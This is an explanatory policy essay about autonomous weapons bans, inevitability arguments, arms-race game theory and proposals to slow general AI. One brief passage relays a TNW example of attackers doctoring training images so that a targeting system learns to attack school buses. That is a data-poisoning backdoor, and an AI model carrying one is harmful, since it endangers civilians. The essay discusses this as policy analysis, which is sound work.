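# If autonomous weapons cannot be banned, can AI-enabled abuse and repression still be avoided?

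## The argument and its parts

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on a ban. In November 2026 they gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

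Some people conclude from this record that if governments will not give up a weapon, they will not give up using AI to watch, sort and subdue their own populations either. They think the remaining decision is what to do about AI itself. Does that follow? If states never ban autonomous weapons, can people still avoid the abuse and repression that AI makes possible, and if so, at what point would they have to act?

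### Terms

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems has spent years on a definition. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, and even if it destroys only objects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), compares such a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves. His example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. A 2021 UN report described the use of Kargus against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

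The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, instead defines autonomous weapons as those that work "without meaningful human control" (Jones 2020, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*). If a drone's operator has two seconds to approve each strike that a computer proposes, the drone arguably falls outside the Geneva wording because a human intervenes, yet few people would call that control meaningful. Conversely, Jones and Russell both exclude missile defence because its targets are missiles, while the Geneva draft has no such exemption and only keeps open the possibility of adding one. The wider the definition, the more the states that already own such systems would have to give up, so the prospects of a ban depend partly on what it would cover.

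*Repression* here means a government's use of surveillance, censorship, detention or force to stop people from opposing it. The usual example is the Chinese state's AI-based surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's north-west. *Abuse* is broader and covers any use of AI against people by those who hold power over them or wish to harm them, whether a police force, a company or a private person. An employer who runs an AI system over staff messages to find and dismiss union organisers commits abuse but not repression. Using an autonomous weapon is not always abuse, since a country under invasion may use one against the invader's tanks. But a government that sends autonomous armed drones against a demonstration is using such weapons for both abuse and repression.

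*General AI* means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, so it can be used for war and repression even if nobody built it for either. A model that summarises letters for a hospital could also sort a million intercepted messages by what each writer thinks of the government, and the operator would only have to change the instructions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a more demanding notion that he calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can take any action open to a person working at a computer, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

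A *prohibition* is a binding rule that forbids making, holding or using a thing, such as the ban on blinding lasers. China and the United States had both developed such lasers before the ban took effect in 1998, but armies did not go on to use them, as The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* points out in defence of a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. *Use limits* are weaker rules that allow a thing to exist but govern what people may do with it. The Geneva draft, for instance, would confine a weapon to a defined area.

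Finally, a technology has *dual use* when the same parts, software or skills serve both civilian and military or repressive purposes. Hobbyists and delivery firms fly small quadcopters, for example, and the software that lets a self-driving car track pedestrians can let a quadcopter track a person. Russell adds that the weapon is in one respect easier to make, because it meets military standards if it works 80% of the time, while a self-driving car must not make mistakes.

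### The four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. States cannot reach an effective ban on autonomous weapons.
2. The obstacles to that ban also stand in the way of any ban on tools of repression. They are the large advantage to the user, the civilian parts, the difficulty of inspection, and the power of a few states to block agreement.
3. So once the technology exists, nobody can prevent its abuse.
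4. General AI supplies the technology.

If all four hold, then abuse and repression arrive with general AI, and nothing that governments decide afterwards will keep them out.

Step 1 rests on the four obstacles that step 2 lists. The military advantage is real, because an autonomous weapon needs fewer people and no radio link that an enemy could jam. Russia's delegation told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it already saw big advantages in these weapons and no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The weapons use civilian parts, so no one can cut off the supply without also cutting off ordinary trade. Inspection is hard because autonomy lies largely in software, and an inspector cannot tell from a drone's frame and motors whether a person approves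 its strikes. Even after an attack, A News notes, public information does not always show how far humans took part. Finally, the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up what all the others want.

The argument depends on step 2 more than it appears to, because the Geneva talks hardly address repression. The experts' draft is based on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Their final report is narrower than many delegations wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) recounts that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes, and that the adopted text refers only to humanitarian law where earlier versions had referred to all international law. A Geneva treaty on these lines would therefore not cover a police force that tracks dissidents in peacetime, even if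 every country signed it.

Anyone who argues from weapons to repression is arguing by analogy, and has to show that each obstacle to banning weapons is also an obstacle to preventing repression. Some of them seem at first to be. A ruler who fears revolt gains a great deal from AI that can watch everyone, and more still if machines loyal to one person can replace soldiers and officials, a prospect that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. Cameras, phones and face recognition are civilian goods, and the computers that process the data are on the government's own territory, where foreign inspectors rarely go. The blocking power of a few states is different because it comes from the voting rule of one forum, not from the technology, and a parliament that wants to restrict its own police doesn't need consensus among foreign governments.

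There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is that states cannot *prohibit* a technology, while step 3 is that nobody can *prevent its abuse*. Prohibition is only one means of prevention. Courts can throw out evidence and send officials to prison, legislatures can refuse funding, and companies can decline to sell. Step 3 follows only if whatever makes a treaty fail also makes all of these fail. That may be true of some countries, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

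Step 4 also needs care, because much of the technology already exists. Russell judged that all the components of an autonomous weapon were available by 2015 and would not be hard to combine, and face recognition already works without general AI. The step is more plausible if it claims only that general AI would make existing tools cheaper and more capable and let fewer people run them. But in that case, holding back general AI would have a limited benefit, since the drones and cameras already in service would remain.

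### Where the three positions part

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, more than disputes over material facts. This fits part of the present debate well, because the three camps read the history of technology very differently. It fits the four steps less well, because one can investigate whether inspectors can verify a given limit or whether a court has restrained a police force.

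The first camp would build the technology before others do. Its members accept the four steps and add the *inevitability claim*: people will build and use a technology that gives a large advantage, whatever anyone decides. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of Mechanize, a company devoted to automating the whole economy, state the claim most clearly in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. Their subject is jobs, but their test case is nuclear weapons, which many states built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. For policy on general AI, the claim is a reason to move fast, but accepting it does not require accepting step 3. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and deny only that humanity can forgo such a technology altogether.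 Someone could therefore share their view of history and still support strict limits on police use of AI.

A second camp also accepts the four steps but rejects the inevitability claim. Its members conclude that if nobody can control the uses of general AI once it exists, the time to act is before then, by delaying or capping its development through agreement, law or the developers' own choice. This commits them to the awkward view that states cannot agree to give up one class of weapon but can agree to hold back something far more useful. Jones, who was arguing for a weapons treaty, wrote that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they could avoid a reckless race towards general AI. An FLI post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, likewise treats governing these weapons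 as practice for governing general AI. A reader commenting under the post was not confident that weapons are a fair test. The second camp's position depends on weapons not being a fair test, or on step 1 being false.

The third camp would accept the technology and limit its uses. Its members deny step 2, step 3, or both. Some hold that repression at home differs so much from war abroad that we can learn little about it from the failure in Geneva. Others grant the obstacles but deny that a complete ban is necessary. Jones himself saw many undeveloped options between a ban and nothing, such as national law, political declarations and agreements outside the CCW. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) combined a partial ban with regulation, recommending that autonomous weapons that target people directly be prohibited and the rest be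 confined to military objectives. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thoni, the Swiss president of the November conference, similarly described the coming work as sorting the weapons that humanitarian law can prohibit from those that states can only regulate. For general AI, this approach would mean letting development continue and writing rules about who may use it for what. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues that people can also steer development itself, pushing some technologies ahead of others without stopping them all.

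Some authors hold views from more than one camp. Amodei calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable", which sounds like the first camp, but in the same essay he asks for limited rules now and stronger ones if the evidence comes to support them. These positions are compatible because the narrow inevitability claim is about whether a technology gets built, while step 3 is about what people can do with it afterwards.

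### Two words that shift

Much of the argument's force comes from two words that each have a weak and a strong sense.

The first is "unattainable", as applied to a weapons ban. It may mean that states will never agree, because something permanent about the technology or world politics prevents it, or only that they will not agree now. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had this difference in mind when she said after the November conference that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", as A News reported. Even if agreement is possible later, delay may make it harder. In the comments on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, one participant guessed that AI weapons were relatively easy to agree on at the time, and that this would change in proportion to their use on the battlefield. Jones also warned that the chance for preventive rules has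 probably passed once armies depend on the weapons or factories mass-produce them.

"Unattainable" may instead mean that no ban will include every major power. Many other states could still agree to a treaty. The ban on anti-personnel landmines came about outside the UN, and Russell points out that the UN General Assembly, unlike the CCW, can act without unanimity. The CCW's consensus rule and the opposition of Russia and the United States are good evidence that states cannot agree on a ban now, and that they cannot get those two countries to join one, but much weaker evidence that a ban will never be possible.

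The other word, "avoidable", could mean that abuse can be prevented entirely, or that its scale or severity can be reduced, with fewer victims or less harm to each. Almost no law entirely prevents what it prohibits, but people don't usually think laws are pointless for that reason. The landmine treaty did not rid the world of mines, but states had destroyed 46 million of them since it came into being, according to a count in The Conversation that is now about a decade old.

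Austria's parliament and courts can decide what Austrian police may fly, with or without a treaty that Russia has signed. Russia sees no need for new prohibitions, so a treaty binding Russia is very likely unattainable in the next two years. If this is shortened to "a ban is unattainable", it can seem to follow that the use of autonomous weapons against civilians is unavoidable, and that the people of Vienna should expect armed drones over their demonstrations. That inference wrongly extends a claim about one government over two years to every government, permanently.

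The same reasoning is less mistaken when the danger comes from abroad. Austria's laws would not protect it from a foreign army that kept autonomous weapons, and if one powerful country stays out of a treaty, the result in war can be nearly as bad as having no treaty. Austria's laws also would not protect a demonstrator in Moscow from repression.

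## The first position: the technology cannot be stopped, so build it first

The first camp thinks somebody will build any technology that gives a large enough advantage, so a government or company that holds back only lets others have it first. For example, if a country gives up autonomous weapons and a hostile neighbour keeps them, the country is weaker and its people are no safer. The camp's members base their case on the history of invention and on how rivals behave when neither trusts the other.

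### The evidence from history

Barnett and colleagues compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the aluminium smelting method that the industry still uses. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained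 GPT-4 two years later. The world would have had cheap aluminium even if Hall had given up chemistry, and by the same reasoning, if one laboratory gives up general AI, another will build it.

They also point to the Aztecs, who had irrigated fields, cities on street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, although their civilisation had evolved separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies find it whatever their customs.

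This evidence shows that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. It is much weaker evidence that inventions can't be stopped, because nobody was trying to stop aluminium or the telephone. The convergence is also rather loose. In the essay's own example, people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, on papyrus in Egypt and on bark paper in Mesoamerica. If weapons follow the same pattern, we should expect several armies to automate targeting, but we can't tell whether they will target missiles or people.

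The third argument is better because it concerns technologies that governments did try to stop. Barnett and colleagues argue that only technologies without substitutes are a fair test. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also make electricity at a similar cost. The main example is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which states built despite efforts to prevent it. The essay also cites two other failures. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

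They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception. But they argue that even a perfected cloning technique would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning a person became feasible. So their claim is narrower than the image of the stream suggests. They claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can bring.

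That claim is reasonable, but it is only useful if we can judge the advantage beforehand. If we call an advantage overwhelming only after states have refused to give it up, no case could count against the claim. Even nuclear weapons, the best example, belong to only nine states.

For autonomous weapons, the result of the test depends on the use. In August 2020 a program by the company Heron Systems beat a US Air Force fighter pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. TNW's *Why it doesn't make sense to ban autonomous weapons* (2021) infers that humans are too slow to be kept reliably in control against such opponents. A remotely piloted aircraft is a poor substitute for an autonomous one in that kind of fight. But if the target is one person in a town, a drone whose operator approves the shot does nearly the same job as an autonomous one, at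 least until the enemy jams the radio link. By the first camp's own test, weapons that hunt individual people should be easier to give up than weapons that fight other machines.

General AI passes the test more clearly than any single weapon. The obvious substitute is human labour, perhaps with better tools, but Barnett and colleagues think AI will outcompete it. Someone with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect the same to be true of nearly every job, so they think a country that declined to use AI would fall behind in nearly everything.

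### Competition as the mechanism

The historical cases need an explanation because governments, unlike streams, make decisions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered one in his doctoral work in the early 2010s and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Dafoe separates several views that scholars label *technological determinism*. The most extreme is that technology is a force with its own direction, and people serve it. A milder view, which he calls technological politics, is that people build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia of what people have already built, as in American cities that spread out around the car and now cannot easily do without it. Other scholars stress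 unintended consequences, so that history follows neither a plan nor a fixed path. Social constructivists oppose all of these views. They study particular inventions closely and find people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning designs. Dafoe observed that scholars tend to find choice when they look at single decisions and necessity when they look at centuries. He thinks each group may be right about what it studies.

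Dafoe argues that any group can ignore a new technology until another group adopts it and gains money or military power. Everyone else then has to copy the adopters or lose resources to them. Historians have a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Competition can have this effect without a war because governments can foresee the danger, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes.

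Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was forgotten. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

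Japan's restraint lasted some two hundred years, a long delay, but the first camp can take its end as proof that restraint lasts only until a stronger rival appears. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that Japan could hold back only because the sea protected it, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. The sea doesn't protect the United States and China from each other's AI. Wiblin also doubted that a country like Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, shapes its policies out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

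This kind of competition explains why states build weapons better than it explains why they repress their people. A state without modern arms may lose a war to one that has them, but it is less obvious that a state loses anything to its rivals by not tracking its dissidents. The argument would have to show that repression makes a country stronger against its rivals.

### The killer-robot dispute of 2015

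In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ackerman (2015) answered that nobody would be able to prevent such robots from existing. His main reason, quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, is that companies that want delivery drones are already paying for longer flights, heavier loads and more autonomy, which armies also want, and nobody is going to stop that research.

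Ackerman also argued that the robots might be an improvement on human soldiers. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes this part of his case at length. A soldier's rules of engagement depend on whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at the soldier and whether it has been fired, and Ackerman thought existing sensors could detect these things. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars. He said a car that is 5% more likely than you to keep you safe is worth having even if it sometimes crashes, and that if armed robots could reduce casualties, people might have a duty to develop them.

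The argument that armed robots would save lives is separate from the argument that they cannot be stopped. Saving lives would be a reason to build them whether or not anyone could stop their development. If they would not save lives, the fact that someone will build them is at most a reason to prepare.

Others agreed with Ackerman about bans. Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign for a ban, argued against one in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. The Cipher Brief published the argument that terrorists and rogue regimes will automate regardless of the law, so a ban might only stop law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

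Toby Walsh, who had helped to publish the letter, replied to Galliott in The Conversation that stigma limits the use of banned weapons even when some states break the ban or never join it. He also complained that Galliott never said where an arms race would end. That is a fair complaint against the whole first camp, because "build first" is advice only about the next step, and the rival will then respond. In Gizmodo, George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, objected that Ackerman had considered only robots that keep to the ethics their makers give them. Dvorsky feared rival systems that fight each other too fast for anyone to follow. Kerr, in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, rejected the terms of the debate. For him the question was whether such weapons are right, and a ban's failure to stop people from making them would not answer it.

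The objection that matters most for repression came from a Vice writer, who thought it "hardly a given" that the people who program and command these weapons would care about sparing civilians. Without that care, software that can distinguish civilians from fighters doesn't protect civilians. Ackerman had in mind an army that wants to obey the law and sometimes fails. A ruler who sends armed robots against a crowd can write different rules, for instance that anyone still in the square after ten o'clock is a target, and the robots will apply them without the hesitation soldiers might feel.

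Ackerman's prediction has held up well. According to Issues in Science and Technology, more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable autonomous weapons by 2022, and some were already in use in wars. But governments never adopted the ban, so we don't know whether it would have worked. We would expect the same outcome if a ban could have worked but the major powers preferred not to try it.

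### The arms race as a game

A simple game shows when fear of a rival is enough to make both sides build. Two governments, ours and a rival's, each decide whether to build a weapon or refrain. In each cell, the first number is ours and the second is the rival's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We refrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **We build** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

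Suppose we and the rival play once. Building gives us 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. We do better by building in either case, and so does the rival. So both build and end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by refraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the first camp usually has in mind.

But governments face each other year after year. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each refrains from building until it finds the other building, then builds forever. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives each round relative to the one before it. Lasting restraint is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).

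Now suppose that one side cheats and the other finds out after k rounds. The cheater gets 4 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every round after that, for a total of (4 − 3d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, which simplifies to

d^k ≥ 1/3.

If d is 0.9, restraint survives a delay of up to 10 rounds, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 is about 0.31. If d is 0.6, it survives a delay of only 2 rounds. If each round lasts a year, two patient governments with a d of 0.9 could keep an agreement even if their inspectors needed a decade to find a secret programme. A leader who expects to lose office or go to war soon cares less about later rounds, and with a d of 0.6 would need inspectors who could find the programme within two years.

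Competition alone, then, doesn't make building inevitable. The outcome also depends on how patient the players are and how quickly they can detect cheating. Much of the first camp's case amounts to saying that the detection delay, k, is very large for AI. TNW's article argues this outright, saying that AI development is much less visible than a uranium enrichment plant and so "nearly impossible to police". If that is right, restraint fails, but better inspection could make the claim false.

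The game's most serious omission for general AI is that a head start might be permanent. Suppose that by the time the rival discovers the cheating, there is a probability p that it can no longer catch up and the cheater keeps getting 4 in every round. The condition for restraint becomes (1 − p)d^k ≥ 1/3. With d at 0.9 and p at one half, the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from 10 rounds to 3. Once p reaches two thirds, restraint fails however fast the inspectors are. People who expect the first general AI to give its owner a decisive lead therefore have a much stronger reason to race than people who expect rivals to catch up within a year or so.

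The real world also has more than two players. A threat to build for ever is dangerous if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms, because one false alarm would end the agreement. Governments can choose options between building and refraining, such as doing the research without producing the weapon. The table also counts only the payoffs to governments. Two governments that get 3 each by leaving each other alone may both be using AI against their own citizens, and the table would not show it.

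### What the first camp would do about general AI

This position implies that general AI should be built quickly, and Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They expect full automation to bring medical cures and great material abundance, and would speed it up for those benefits alone.

Others argue from national security, so they care about who builds the technology first. Marks (2020) argues in *The Case for Killer Robots* that lethal AI is unavoidable if the United States is to survive and thrive. According to a briefing reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association, American leaders have said the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In the game, this is the fear of being left with 0. Applied to general AI, the same reasoning is a case for giving a country's own laboratories the chips and electricity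 they need, and against any limit that would slow them more than rival countries' laboratories. Amodei also wants democracies to be armed with powerful AI, though within limits that put him closer to the third position.

On this view, a lead in AI provides defence and deterrence. A country with better AI could find the weaknesses in its own networks before an attacker did, or shoot down drones that its soldiers were too slow to hit. It could also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate in kind.

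Speed can conflict with security, however. TNW's article warns that attackers can tamper with AI training data. In its example, someone doctors a picture of a tank so that it turns into a school bus when the developers' software shrinks it for training, and the targeting system learns to attack school buses as well as tanks. Developers in a hurry have less time to check for tampering, and a lead is worth little if the other side can corrupt or steal the system.

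Deterrence may stop a foreign government from sending drones over the border, but it also doesn't protect people from their own government, which is where most repression comes from. A state that acquires general AI quickly to deter a rival also makes it available to its own police. Members of the first camp can reply that courts and elections will keep the police in check, and in some countries that may be true. But then they are relying on limits on how the technology is used, which contradicts their view that nobody can prevent abuse once it exists.

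### When, by whom and in what form

Even if the first camp is right that somebody will eventually build general AI, it may still matter a great deal who builds it, when, and what they build. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but treat the delay as unimportant because the outcome is the same. Yet a ten-year delay matters to people who live under a surveillance state, or who would otherwise have lived under one.

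Those who want to race for security reasons already accept that any of several countries could build the technology first, since otherwise racing would be pointless. They therefore cannot also claim that everything important about the future is fixed. This objection mostly does not apply to Barnett and colleagues, who want automation sooner for its benefits and do not argue that a particular country should have it.

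It is harder to say whether people can change the form of a technology. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could in principle have invented before the car. He thinks work on AI safety can have this kind of effect, and supports it for that reason, but he is cautious about how much it changes. For example, researchers worried about safety developed a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Companies then found they needed the method to make a useful product, so without those researchers it might have arrived perhaps two years later. Dafoe says that redirecting a technology requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads, and that people are bad at both.

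### Does believing it make it true?

Predictions that a technology was inevitable have been badly wrong before. In 2024 Dave Karpf, who studies the history of ideas about technology, reviewed WIRED magazine's coverage of human cloning. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on cloning people, and WIRED's contributors kept arguing that this would make no difference. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that if he did not clone a human, someone else would. In February 2001 a cover story predicted that someone would do it within twelve months. The head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that it had probably happened already, because it was "too bloody easy", but nobody had done it.

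Karpf thinks these writers imagined science as the work of lone geniuses who ignore the rules. But producing Dolly took 277 attempts, and a secret project to clone a human would have needed a whole team willing to risk their careers by lying to their university's review board. It would also have needed money that private investors seldom put into basic research. He calls inevitability a "rhetorical dodge" that turns an argument about whether to do something into one about when. He sees the same dodge when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that general AI is nearly certain and that somebody else will build it if OpenAI doesn't.

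The comparison with cloning has limits. Private companies already fund general AI on a large scale, so a government could not hold it back by withdrawing research grants, and its builders have no need to hide. Barnett and colleagues would add that cloning offered nobody a quick advantage. Still, the episode shows that "if I don't, someone else will" can be false even when confident experts say it and rich customers are waiting.

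It does not show that believing something is inevitable makes it happen. People believed that cloning was inevitable, and the belief did not produce a clone. Saying that a ban is inevitable does not produce one either. In 2015 Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* called autonomous weapons "a doomed technology" because so many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter.

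Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s, feared that people who came to rely on computers would surrender to the political and economic forces that direct technology, as The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes. In his interview, Dafoe summarises a similar complaint from critics of today's AI companies, that if everyone speaks of general AI as certain to come, citizens stop asking whether they want it. He answers that reformers with a naive picture of history will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. Both Dafoe and the critics could be right, since people can give up too early in some cases and struggle uselessly in others.

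In an arms race, believing that a weapon is inevitable can make it so, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the repeated game, lasting restraint is a stable outcome if d^k is at least 1/3, but so is building by both sides from the start, since neither gains by refraining alone. Suppose we think the rival will refrain for as long as we do with probability q, and will otherwise build regardless of what we do. Refraining is then the better choice if q is at least (1 − d^k)/(2d^k). With d at 0.9, this threshold is about 6% if the detection delay k is one round, 35% if it is five rounds, and 93% if it is ten.

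If detection is slow, a government that publicly says the race cannot be stopped may cause its rival to give up on restraint, even though both would have preferred restraint. Faster detection makes such talk less dangerous, because an agreement can then survive a good deal of mistrust. But if detection is slower still, or the first to build gains a lead that nobody can reverse, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice, and the first camp would be right to expect a race.

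## The second position: slow general AI, because its uses cannot be controlled afterwards

The second camp also expects governments to abuse general AI if they get it, but takes this as a reason to prevent general AI, or at least delay it. For example, a parliament may doubt that it could ever stop its intelligence service from using a machine to read everyone's messages, but it may still be able to stop a company from building the machine.

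### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made this argument long before general AI looked close. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) discusses robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means making things atom by atom. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large plants, but Joy thought these newer technologies would need little more than knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus that one person releases can keep spreading on its own.

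Joy therefore feared the lone attacker more than the police state. But he was also disturbed by a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describing a future in which a small elite controls large systems of machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bomb had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the reasoning. This part of Joy's essay bears most directly on repression, because rulers with enough machines no longer need people to work and fight, and so lose a reason to keep them content.

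Joy considered building defences and rejected the idea. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones, like an immune system for the living world. Joy answered that such a system might attack what it was supposed to protect, as real immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that the only realistic choice was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

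Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that other states and terrorists could then easily copy them. General AI is similarly expensive to train but easy to copy if someone steals the files. But the United States could do without biological weapons, and no industry depended on selling them.

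Joy recognized that the newer technologies would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Governments could monitor nuclear weapons partly because tests release measurable radioactivity and because military and civilian nuclear work were reasonably separate. Companies would develop the newer technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary firms, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Engineers would also need something like a Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

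Kurzweil replied, most fully in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that giving up a whole field would drive it underground. Responsible researchers would stop while irresponsible ones carried on, and society would lose the people who could build defences. His model was the computer virus, which has mostly remained a nuisance because people who write protective software know as much as people who write viruses. He would give up particular technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but not entire fields.

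This reply is weaker for general AI than for genetic engineering, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is harder to hide than a small biology laboratory. That difference would shrink if developers learned to train general AI with far less computing power. Kurzweil's point about defences also assumes that the attacker is an outsider. Antivirus software can protect a journalist from a criminal, but it does little against a police force that can order the phone company to hand over her records.

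### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge had already explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to choose the right moment to act. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. People could easily have planned towns differently then, but they didn't know there was a reason to.

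The second camp stresses how hard it is to act late. Acting late on surveillance may be even harder than Collingridge's dilemma implies, because the people who would have to demand a change are being watched.

But the difficulty of knowing effects early counts against the second camp. If we can't foresee what a new technology will do, we can hardly know that nobody will be able to control general AI. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, describes two failed forecasts about nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Brown and Duguid think such forecasters extrapolate from the technology and leave out regulators, protesters, costs and rival industries.

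*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with FLI, makes the most detailed current case against building general AI. Its chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* tries to avoid relying on a detailed forecast by applying a short test to any danger. Would highly capable, general and autonomous AI make the danger possible on a new scale? Does anyone stand to gain from it? Do institutions exist that would effectively prevent it? Aguirre thinks we have a big problem wherever the answers are yes, yes and no. For mass surveillance, the first two answers are clearly yes. The third depends on the country, and Aguirre is pessimistic. He doubts that regulation would keep governments from using powerful AI for surveillance and weapons, and says people might adapt, "but only with much more time".

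In response to his dilemma, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, rather than giving up on building new ones. For general AI, this would favour slow adoption in stages. For example, a police force that keeps its human analysts for some years can switch the AI off if it goes wrong, which it couldn't do if it had dismissed them in the first month.

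### What today's advocates would stop

Aguirre's main target is AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter as the danger increases. He also proposes limits on computing power, counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

| | Total operations, including training | Operations per second when running |
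|---|---|---|
| **Developer must report above** | 10^25 | 10^18 |
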